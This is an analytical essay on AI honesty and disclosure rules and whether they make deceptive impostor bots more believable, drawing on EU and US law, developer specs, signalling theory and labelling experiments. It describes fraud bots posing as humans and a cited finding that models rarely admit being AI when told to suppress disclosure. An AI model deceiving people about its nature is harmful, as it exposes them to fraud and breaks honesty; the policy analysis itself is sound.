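# Whether Honesty Norms for AI Systems Make Deceptive Bots More Believable

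## What honesty norms for AI require, and three ways an impostor could profit

An honesty norm for AI is a rule that an AI system must not deceive people, especially about being an AI. Developers set such rules for their own models, legislatures write them into law, and others are a matter of custom. Most require disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or that an AI made the text or picture they are seeing. The European Union, China and a dozen American states have passed disclosure laws. Supporters expect these laws to reduce deception, but the laws may also make people easier to fool by getting them used to honest bots.

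Someone who uses AI assistants every day might come to expect bots to identify themselves. The chat windows at her bank and airline open with a notice that an AI is answering, and when she once asked her phone's assistant whether it was a person, it said no. If a language model then sends her friendly messages on a language-exchange app under the name Daniel and never mentions what it is, she might not ask, because she expects a bot to say so. The people running it could wait about three weeks before bringing up an investment.

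Daniel is an impostor, meaning a bot, or a person using one, that deceives others about what or who it is to gain from them. Her bank's assistant is an honest bot, meaning an automated system that follows the disclosure rule. Whether her years of using honest bots made her more vulnerable to impostors depends partly on what the rules require and whom they apply to.

### What developers tell their models

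Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains them on a public document it calls a constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its rule that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The same line forbids deceiving people into thinking they are talking with a person, so the duty applies even if no one asks. It also applies when Claude plays another character. A shop may rename the model and give it a personality, but the character can't claim to be a human employee. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction. A user who sets up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human isn't trying to find out whether Claude is an AI.

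OpenAI has handled the question differently. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, made honesty a default. The model should not mislead anyone, either by stating falsehoods or by withholding something that would materially change the person's understanding. But a company building on the model could switch that default off with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's example is a bot called Fred, which runs on GPT-4 and whose developer wants to keep that secret. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, OpenAI marks as compliant a reply in which Fred says it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". Fred is truthful about being a bot but not about which model it runs on. OpenAI added that misleading people with its models' output may break its usage policies, which bind the customer rather than the model.

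On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, one of them honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That definition is too broad to settle what Fred may say. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail, is essentially the same, and explicit instructions can still override many of the defaults.

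These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI conceded in the 2025 version of the Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Each document also covers only one company's models. People who download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can freely run and retrain, set their own rules for it.

### What the law requires of chatbots

The broadest of the disclosure laws is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk systems, which it moved to December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

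For chatbots, the duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where this is obvious, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

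How much this requires in practice depends on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding but which national authorities will rely on. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the system an "assistant". The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companions. It reads the "obvious" exception narrowly, applying it only when an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that the person is confused. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

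American law is patchier. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to a bot's user rather than its maker. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to prompt a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Clear disclosure removes liability. The law might well cover Daniel's investment pitch, but arguably not an imaginary fiancé's plea for a loan.

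A newer group of state laws covers companion chatbots, generally defined as bots that act like people and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI, though some require the notice only at the outset and others require it to be repeated. Washington's law has the broadest rule on denial, as providers will have to stop their bots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states impose that rule only where the user is a minor. Some of the laws also restrict bots that pose as licensed professionals. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes, which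 excludes most ordinary customer-service bots.

### What the law requires of AI-made content

A second set of duties covers what an AI produces, whether or not anyone chats with it. Article 50 requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers, the businesses and other bodies that use an AI system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. These are generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

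Only the marking duty had a transition period, which ended on 2 December 2026 and covered systems already on the market before 2 August, according to the European Commission's official questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The marks are little help to someone reading a message on a phone, though. Anthropic has said that its watermarked text will look no different to readers, as Axios reported in *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

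China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on more parties. Companies that offer generative AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for those hidden labels and flag what they find. Users who post AI-made content must declare it. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously removing, altering, forging or concealing a label. This ban on deceptive conduct is unusual, since most disclosure law deals with how honest companies comply.

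### Why a fraudster abroad hardly notices

On paper, Article 50 applies to Daniel's operators wherever they live. The Act covers providers outside the EU if people inside it receive the system's output, unless that happens incidentally or unforeseeably, and a crew that picks European victims can hardly call them unforeseeable. The exemption for private use covers a person who posts a deepfake for fun, but not people who commit fraud for a living, because the European Commission counts any activity that brings someone regular economic benefit as professional. If the operators built Daniel themselves, they are probably his provider and owe the woman on the language app a clear and accessible notice.

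Nobody expects fraud crews to send the notice. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a company with audited accounts and a European office. To collect it from a fraud crew, an authority would have to identify the crew, persuade another government to help, and find the money. The crew has already accepted the risk of prison for the fraud, so a fine for the missing notice adds very little deterrence.

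Disclosure law can still affect the tools an impostor uses. If the crew rents a commercial model whose developer trained it never to deny being an AI, a victim who asks whether it is one may get a true answer. But according to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, and does not explicitly apply to the underlying models. The guidelines only encourage developers of models and other free components to build in disclosure. The legal duty falls on whoever turns the model into a working chatbot, which in Daniel's case is the crew.

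So the rules change how reputable companies behave a good deal and how impostors behave very little. All three ways an honesty norm could help impostors arise from this difference.

### Three routes from honest bots to successful impostors

The first is *inference from silence*, which means concluding that something is human or authentic because it carries no AI disclosure. The woman on the language app did this, and she had some reason to. If nearly all the bots she encounters identify themselves, the absence of a notice is some evidence that she is talking to a person. But it is poor evidence when she most needs it, because bots built to take her money don't identify themselves. People can make the same inference about an unlabeled photograph or product review.

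The second way an impostor could profit is through *borrowed identity*, the use of the name or marks of a trusted company, person or AI system. The impostor may be open about being an AI. Suppose a bot poses as a well-known assistant, gives that assistant's name, politely explains that it is an AI, reports that a subscription payment has failed and asks for a card number. The admission is true, and it may help the impostor because the real assistant would have said the same thing. The impostor exploits the reputation that the real developer built by being honest.

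*Trust in AI as a class* means believing an unknown AI because the well-known ones have been honest. For example, an investment site might offer an unfamiliar "AI adviser" that says it is an AI, earns no commission and has no feelings to cloud its judgement, and then invents the returns. A visitor whose other assistants admit their mistakes and don't flatter may trust this one too. This is the most speculative of the three ways, since it requires people to assume that all AIs share the same character. They might instead judge each product separately, as they do with websites.

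The three routes call for different remedies. Better compliance among honest companies could make the first worse, and it does not help against the second and third, in which the impostor also discloses.

### How the same norm could protect people

But honesty norms also have some fairly direct benefits. The most obvious is fewer undisclosed bots, and so fewer chances for deception, because most automated accounts and phone agents belong to businesses that would rather obey the law than fight it. Norms built into the models themselves also make things harder for impostors, who have to give up the most convenient commercial systems or find ways around their training.

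Disclosure rules also give authorities legal grounds to act against bots that hide what they are. Proving fraud normally requires showing a false statement, a motive and often a loss. Under Article 50, failing to give notice is itself a breach, so an authority that can identify the provider can act before anyone loses money. California's bot law helps less because it requires proof of intent to mislead. Both laws help only when there is someone to sue, so they help most against shady domestic businesses and least against Daniel's crew.

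The remaining benefit is educational. Someone who reads "you are talking to an AI" several times a day learns that bots are common, fluent and often pleasant, and might wonder about Daniel. However, in explaining why it reads the "obvious" exception narrowly, the European Commission observes that people who are generally aware of chatbots do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it.

This last benefit conflicts with inference from silence. People who see a notice may conclude that bots are everywhere, which makes them warier of a stranger who gives no notice, or that bots identify themselves, which makes them less wary. Experiments are needed to find out which conclusion people actually draw, and much of the disagreement about disclosure depends on the answer.

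### Three questions that a disclosure can blur

Arguments about honest AI often conflate three questions a person might ask about a chat partner: whether it is a bot, whether it is who it says it is, and whether it is telling the truth. Ordinary disclosure rules address the first. The Commission's demand that agents name the person they act for partly addresses the second, but anyone can type a name, so giving one doesn't prove identity. The third falls mostly under fraud law rather than disclosure law, and also depends on how much general honesty the developer has managed to train into the model.

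A speaker can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. OpenAI's Fred answers the first question truthfully but gives a false answer about its own make. The invented investment adviser is truthful about being an AI, and may be truthful about its name, but lies about the money. A human clerk at a real bank who reads out correct figures passes all three tests without any label. The AI Act's recitals make clear that meeting the transparency duties does not show that a system or its use is lawful, but a customer who sees the notice at the top of a chat window has no particular reason to know that.

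## What signalling theory predicts when honest bots identify themselves

When some bots announce that they are AI, people can also draw conclusions about the accounts that announce nothing. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies such inferences. In its models, one party knows something, such as whether Daniel is a person, and another must infer it from what Daniel says, does or leaves unsaid. How much a disclosure norm helps or hurts depends partly on how many honest bots and impostors there are, so it is easiest to start with invented numbers.

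### One hundred accounts

Suppose the language app where the woman met Daniel has 100 accounts. Sixty belong to people, 30 are honest bots, perhaps practice partners run by a language school, and 10 are impostors like Daniel, bots that pose as people. Before a disclosure norm exists, no bot says what it is. If she picks an account at random, there is a 40% chance that it is a bot and a 10% chance that it is an impostor.

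Then the honest bots begin to disclose, and the impostors don't.

| Honest bots that disclose | Silent accounts | Chance that a silent account is a person | Chance that it is a bot | Chance that it is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Half | 85 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| All | 70 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

When honest bots identify themselves, a silent account becomes more likely to be a person, so it is correct to treat silence as evidence of one. But the account also becomes slightly more likely to be an impostor, because honest bots leave the silent group while impostors like Daniel stay in it. With H people, B honest bots, M impostors and a compliance rate of c among the honest bots, the chance that a silent account is an impostor is M / (H + (1 − c)B + M), which rises as c rises.

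Whether this hurts her depends on what she is guarding against. If her wariness rises and falls with the chance of meeting a bot, it drops by almost two thirds even as the danger grows. If she is guarding against anyone who wants her money, she has no reason to relax, because there are still six people for every impostor, as there were before the norm.

However, disclosure by honest bots makes it much more useful to catch a dishonest one. Suppose Daniel answers a long message within a second, and she realises that he is a bot. Without the norm, this is weak evidence that he is an impostor, because only 10 of the 40 silent bots are. At half compliance, 10 of 25 are. At full compliance, every silent bot is an impostor, so she can block him, and the app can ban him, before he mentions an investment.

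### How far impostors must decline to offset a relaxed guard

The total harm is the number of encounters with impostors, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. If the average loss is fixed and 5% of 1,000 encounters succeed, there are 50 victims. If people who are used to honest bots become less suspicious and the success rate rises to 6%, there are 60 victims. To get back to 50, encounters have to fall to about 833, a cut of roughly 17%.

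If deceptive bots become more believable, the number of successful deceptions will still not rise as long as encounters with impostors fall by at least 1 minus the old success rate divided by the new one. To use invented rates, a rise in success from 5% to 5.5% would require about 9% fewer encounters, and a doubling to 10% would require half as many.

Her own habits could mean that the number of impostors has to fall further. If she wants to talk to people, she will probably use the notices to skip the honest bots and talk only to silent accounts. In 100 conversations she can then expect to meet 14.3 impostors instead of 10. Together with the higher success rate, this raises the expected number of successful frauds from 0.5 to 0.86. To cancel both effects, the number of impostors on the app would have to fall from 10 to about 5.5. Skipping the honest bots does benefit her, since she also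 meets 86 people instead of 60.

### When another Daniel is worth running

So far the number of impostors has been fixed, but crews decide how many bots to run. A crew that cares only about money will start another conversation if

gain from a victim × success rate > cost of the conversation + expected penalty,

where the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the size of the punishment. Say a victim is worth $2,000 and 5% of conversations succeed, so that a conversation brings in $100 on average. If it costs $80 and the expected penalty is $10, the crew clears $10. At a 6% success rate it clears $30, which is a good reason to run more Daniels. A relaxed guard can therefore increase the number of encounters as well as the share that succeed. Costs and penalties together would now have to rise by more than $30 to make the conversation a losing one, where a little over $10 would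 have done before.

An honesty norm can change every term in this inequality. The success rate can rise or fall, depending on what people conclude from the notices. The gain per victim may shrink if apps ban undisclosed bots as soon as they find them, because a crew then has less time to work on each person. Penalties rise for a domestic company with assets to seize, but hardly at all for a crew abroad.

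Deception should also take more effort, because a crew has to get around the honesty training of commercial models, but the added effort has turned out to be small. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that every text system it evaluated admitted to being AI less than 1.5% of the time when explicitly instructed to suppress disclosure. Giving a system a persona can also reduce disclosure, and asking it to stay in character lowered the rate further. The tests date from March 2026, and deception would become harder if developers trained their models to resist such instructions.

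The inequality also assumes that crews can expand whenever it is profitable. A crew that has run out of stolen photographs or bank accounts to receive the money may be unable to expand, and then the extra profit attracts fewer new impostors.

### Why "I am human" tells her nothing

She could ask Daniel whether he is a person. His answer would be what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no money or effort to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked by an outsider such as a court. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. Two friends arranging to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about which café they are walking to. But a real language learner and Daniel both want her to believe that they are human, and both can easily type the words, so she will get the same answer from either.

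This is a *pooling* outcome, in which different types of sender all send the same message. The listener learns nothing from the message and has to rely on what she already knew. Even if all honest bots disclose what they are, an account that insists it is human is still an impostor with probability 14.3%. In a *separating* outcome, different types send different messages, so the message reveals the sender's type.

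A signal can separate good types from bad only if it costs the bad types more. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with a model in which employers can't tell how productive an applicant is. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who meets it nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and would do better to skip school and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so goes to school. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

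Meeting for coffee is a good signal because it takes a real language learner only an hour, while a crew running bots from another continent would have to send someone. A video call is a good signal only while faking one is much harder for the crew than answering is for a real person. Even a signal that perfectly separates people from bots doesn't separate honest people from dishonest ones, since the crew can put one of its own members on the call.

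Spence's condition also explains why the admission "I am an AI" is a better signal of honesty in some settings than in others. On the language app, it separates the honest bot from the impostor. Daniel would ruin his scheme by saying it, because the scheme depends on her thinking that she has made a friend, while the school's practice bot loses little. A fake bank assistant loses nothing by saying it, so both it and the real one can make the admission, which then doesn't help customers tell them apart.

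Spence's model assumes that employers keep hiring and eventually learn how good each worker is, so experience corrects any false belief about what education shows. This assumption fits the app badly, because the woman may never find out which of her silent contacts were bots. If she believes that silent accounts are people, she could keep believing it for years, at least until one of them asks her for money.

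### When silence counts against the silent

Under some conditions, saying nothing is the worst thing a sender can do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie about it, but may be vague. If a box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer assumes exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the true number.

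Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify the facts and detect when the salesman is withholding something.

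Grossman's argument requires claims that buyers can easily check after the sale, and a guarantee they can enforce if a claim proves false. "I am human" currently meets neither condition, because the woman has no easy test for humanity and Daniel's operators can delete the account as soon as she complains. Grossman also observes that when sellers can guarantee their claims at no cost, buyers will treat an unguaranteed claim as if the seller had said nothing. The woman can't dismiss "I am human" on that basis, because nobody on the app can offer a guarantee. A real person's claim therefore looks the same to her as Daniel's.

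Disclosure rules also reverse the inference from silence in the apple-box example. There, the sellers with the most apples disclose their count, so buyers take silence as a bad sign. On an app where users are looking for people, the rule makes bots identify themselves while people say nothing, so users take silence as a sign that an account belongs to a person. To make silence a bad sign here too, people would need a proof that bots can't obtain, such as a personhood credential.

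Even with such a proof available, some people would stay silent. According to the research summarised in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling is incomplete when disclosure is costly or when the audience can't be sure that the sender has the information. People who value privacy may not want the trouble of getting a credential, and people without the right papers may not be able to get one, so impostors can hide among those who stay silent.

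Unravelling may also stop early when the audience has only a few possible responses. A buyer of apples can pay slightly less for slightly fewer apples, but the woman can only reply or not. Suppose she replies to strangers as long as the chance of an impostor is below 20%. A rise from 10% to 14.3% would not change her behaviour, and the app could hold 14 impostors alongside its 60 people before she stopped replying. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences who choose from a finite set of actions, and finds that in some environments voluntary disclosure leaves a large fraction of bad cases mixed in with the good ones. The audience then does much worse than it would under mandatory disclosure. This supports compulsory rules, but only for senders who can be made to follow them.

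All of these models assume that audiences reason correctly about silence, but real audiences often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have known this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. The game did not involve AI, but receivers without feedback were in much the same position as someone on a language app who rarely learns whether a stranger who didn't say was a bot.

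### Sharing a reputation with impostors

When people can't tell good from bad individually, they judge by the average, and that can hurt the honest as well as the gullible. The best-known model of this is the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth 1 or less to them, which average 0.5. Buyers value that average at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better cars are withdrawn and the average falls again. The same thing happens at any price above zero, so no cars are sold.

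Akerlof argued that dishonesty does harm beyond what the cheats take, because it also drives away honest business. On the language app, that harm would fall on the 60 people. Once the honest bots identify themselves, impostors make up a larger share of the silent group, and a user who knows the odds may stop answering strangers. Akerlof's buyers know the average and trust too little, whereas the woman who falls for Daniel trusts too much because she thinks impostors are rarer than they are. An honesty norm can create either problem, depending on how well people know the odds.

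The model also applies to trust in AI as a class. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge a market by its average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers instead of the one who provides it. A developer that trains an honest assistant improves the reputation of AI in general, and the "AI adviser" that invents its returns benefits from that reputation without contributing to it. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways around the problem. Brand names work partly because a disappointed customer can retaliate by not buying again. But if a bot borrows a real assistant's identity, someone it robs may well retaliate by cancelling the real assistant.

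Biology suggests a limit to this free-riding. In deceptive mimicry, one group of animals (the mimics) benefits from looking like another (the models). According to the review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to models. Mimics tend to be rare. The butterfly survey in *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* counted 1,405 models and 61 mimics. If fake assistants became common enough, people would presumably stop trusting a polite AI that asks for a card number, and the fraud would pay less.

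Protection may depend on the absolute number of models rather than their ratio to mimics, as it did in the simulation reported in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*. Earlier experiments kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics also meant removing models, and the results could not separate the two explanations. The answer makes little difference for honesty norms. Daniel's models are the 60 people, whose number the norm doesn't change. The fake adviser's models are the honest bots, and each additional one makes it more believable under either explanation. A bird also learns from a single bite, while a fraud victim may need weeks to discover the loss and may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

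### What the hundred accounts leave out

The example assumes that she picks accounts at random, but impostors usually write first. Suppose each impostor sends ten opening messages for every one from any other account. She then receives 100 messages from impostors for every 60 from people and 30 from honest bots. Impostors send 53% of her silent messages without disclosure and 62.5% with full disclosure. Either way, a silent stranger who contacts her is more likely to be an impostor than a person, so she is much safer choosing whom to write to.

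The example also counts all 60 people as honest. If five of them are fraudsters who work without a bot, the chance that a silent account is fraudulent is 15% before the norm and 21.4% after it. Even among accounts that passed a perfect test for being human, the chance would be 8.3%. A norm about bots does not stop those five people, so anyone who assumes that humans are safe is still exposed to them.

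Finally, impostors can disclose that they are AI and still deceive users. If four of the ten stop posing as people and present themselves as AI tutors selling a course, the silent group has six impostors among 66 accounts, or 9.1%, which is lower than before the norm existed. The disclosing group has four among 34, or 11.8%. A user who had learned that the AI notice marks the harmless accounts would be trusting the more dangerous group.

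## Experiments on labels: do unlabelled images gain credibility?

The woman on the language app takes the absence of an AI notice as a sign that Daniel is a person. Since 2017, researchers have tested a simpler version of this inference, using headlines and pictures rather than chat partners. They label some items and measure how much people believe the others. Most experiments find that unlabelled items gain some credibility, though usually not much. The evidence is weakest for unlabelled fakes, the items an impostor would use.

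### Warnings on false headlines

This research began with fact-checking. After the 2016 US election, Facebook started marking some false news stories as disputed. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suspected that readers would assume an unmarked story had passed a check and therefore believe it more. They called this the *implied truth effect*.

A simplified version of their model shows why sensible readers might react this way. Suppose that half of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of them and flag the false ones without error. They flag 25 headlines. Of the 75 left, 50 are true, so the chance that an unflagged headline is true rises from 50% to 67%. It would rise to 53% if the checkers examined only 10% of the headlines, and to 91% if they examined 90%. Belief in unflagged headlines still rises in the full model, which allows for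 mistakes by the checkers. A reader who trusts unflagged headlines more is therefore right on average, but in the first example she also gives extra trust to the 25 false ones that nobody checked.

To see whether people do this, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, while the others saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines. Compared with the ratings of the group that saw no warnings, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while headlines the second group saw without a warning gained 0.011. This gain was about the same for false and true headlines.

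In a second experiment, some participants saw a much bolder warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, on three quarters of the false headlines. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, answered whether they would consider sharing each story. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The increase for true headlines was smaller, from 40.9% to 44.5%.

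The researchers had told participants beforehand that unstamped headlines might be unchecked. Even so, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps believed afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Small print explaining what a missing label means may therefore not prevent this inference.

Warnings reduce belief in fakes overall only when the share of fakes that carry one exceeds *g* / (*g* + *w*), where *w* is how much a warning lowers belief in a fake and *g* is how much belief rises in a fake without one. This threshold is about 26% based on the accuracy ratings and about 32% based on the sharing answers. Pennycook and colleagues give one third.

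### German Instagram users and AI images

The closest test for AI images is in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026). In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in random order. Six had news photographs of real events. The other six had fake images, nearly all made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. The rest saw a label on three of the six fakes, picked at random, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another.

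For each post, participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered a fake's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Unlabelled images gained 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.031. This is the *implied authenticity effect*, a rise in the perceived authenticity of unlabelled items when other items carry AI labels. It was about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect on fakes.

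An impostor benefits only if fake images gain credibility. Real photographs gained a statistically significant 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. At face value this is reassuring, because a label does no harm by making people slightly more willing to believe genuine news photographs.

But the study was too small to establish that fakes gain less. The estimated difference was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013, which is compatible with fakes gaining anywhere from nearly 0.04 less than real photographs to 0.01 more. Pawelczyk and colleagues call the evidence weak and ask for larger samples. In the headline experiments, by contrast, false headlines gained as much as true ones in perceived accuracy and more in willingness to share.

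The choice of fakes may matter too. Even without labels, participants doubted most of them, giving the AI images average scores between 0.11 and 0.39, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 for the real photographs. A picture of Putin and Trump at dinner is easy to doubt with or without a label. Daniel's profile picture shows a man in a café. If the woman can't tell it from a real photograph, the missing label gives her as much reason to believe it as it would a real one, so 0.024 may be a better guide than 0.011 to how much he gains. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary how convincing the fakes were.

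The share of fakes that must be labelled for labels to help overall is lower for images than for headlines. It is about 17% if unlabelled fakes gain 0.019, and 11% if they gain 0.011. Platforms may well label enough, since an audit cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. But that calculation averages over everyone who posts AI images. A fraud crew doesn't label its own pictures, so unless a platform does, those pictures gain credibility and avoid the loss a label would cause.

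*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes a larger project that also found the effect. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI media carried labels, unlabelled content seemed more authentic. The German result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one small set of pictures.

### Real photographs with false stories

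Instead of using AI pictures, Daniel's crew can steal photographs of a real man and attach a false name and life story to them. No disclosure rule requires an AI label on a photograph that AI didn't make. One experiment tested a similar case.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU in April 2025. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on all the AI images. For the last group, a third of the images were mislabelled, either AI images without a label or human-made images with one.

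Even when every label was correct, a missing label indicated only that a human had made the picture, not whether the post's claim was true. Half of the posts with human-made pictures were false, including one that used a real photograph to illustrate a story about an unknown species in Chernobyl. People who saw labels were nevertheless worse at rejecting these false posts than people who saw none (p = 0.002). The regression coefficients imply that labels raised a typical participant's chance of believing a false claim with a human-made picture by roughly three percentage points, from about 28%.

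This is a worse mistake than the one in the headline experiments. Readers in those experiments had some reason to trust unflagged headlines more, because the flags had removed false stories from the unflagged group. Here the labels removed true and false stories in equal numbers. Participants seem to have inferred that a story was true because a person made its picture, much as someone on the language app might infer that Daniel is honest because he is human.

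Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have misread the AI label as a fact-check and assumed that the platform had caught all the false claims. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI fakes and away from ordinary deception. The second explanation would also help impostors, since someone looking for signs of AI might pay less attention to a request for money.

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but they also made people doubt true ones. Across all posts, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at discernment, the ability to tell genuine from fake. They scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.47 for those without labels, where 0 means guessing. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

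The paper also concludes, on weaker evidence, that people are more likely to fall for false claims with unlabelled AI images when labels are in use. Participants whose labels were partly wrong believed more of the false claims with AI images than participants whose labels were all correct. But some of those images lacked the warning that the second group saw, which could explain the difference without any implied authenticity effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the unlabelled AI images with the same images in the group that saw no labels.

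### Suspicion as a counterweight

Seeing an AI label can also remind people that AI images are common. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) tested whether seeing labelled synthetic images affected people's belief that later, unlabelled synthetic images were made by humans. The total effect was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to two reactions that roughly cancelled out, with the missing label making the later images seem more authentic and the earlier labels making people more suspicious in general.

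This result reflects both lessons the woman might draw from her bank's AI notice, that bots identify themselves and that bots are everywhere. The two may not always balance. Someone who sees a label on every tenth picture for years may stop noticing the reminder that AI images are common, but still assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Or she may catch a few unlabelled fakes and stop trusting the labelling system.

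Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found signs of suspicion. Among participants who had seen only correct labels, 67.3% reported noticing AI images without a label, although there were none. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this answer. Still, the result suggests that many people don't assume labels catch every AI image.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested whether labelling some headlines as AI-generated changed ratings of the unlabelled ones. It found no significant effect, whether a human or an AI had written the unlabelled headlines. Labels marking headlines as false also had no significant effect on unlabelled true ones, although Pennycook and colleagues had found a gain there. The analysis was exploratory and could easily have missed a gain of 0.01, so a small effect remains possible, but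 the result makes a large one less likely for headlines.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What carried labels | What people judged | Change for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | Half of the false headlines | Accuracy | Up 0.011 on a 0–1 scale |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second experiment | Three quarters of the false headlines | Willingness to share | False headlines up from 29.8% to 36.2%, true ones from 40.9% to 44.5% |
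| Altay and Gilardi | Some headlines | Ratings of headlines | No significant change |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Half of the AI images | Whether the event happened | Up 0.019 on a 0–1 scale: 0.024 for real photographs, 0.011 (not significant) for AI images |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Some AI media in news posts | Authenticity | Up |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Synthetic political images seen earlier | Whether a human made the image | Near zero for synthetic images |
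| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | All AI images, or two thirds of them plus some human-made ones | Truth of the claim | Belief in false claims with human-made images up about 3 points; no significant change for true ones |

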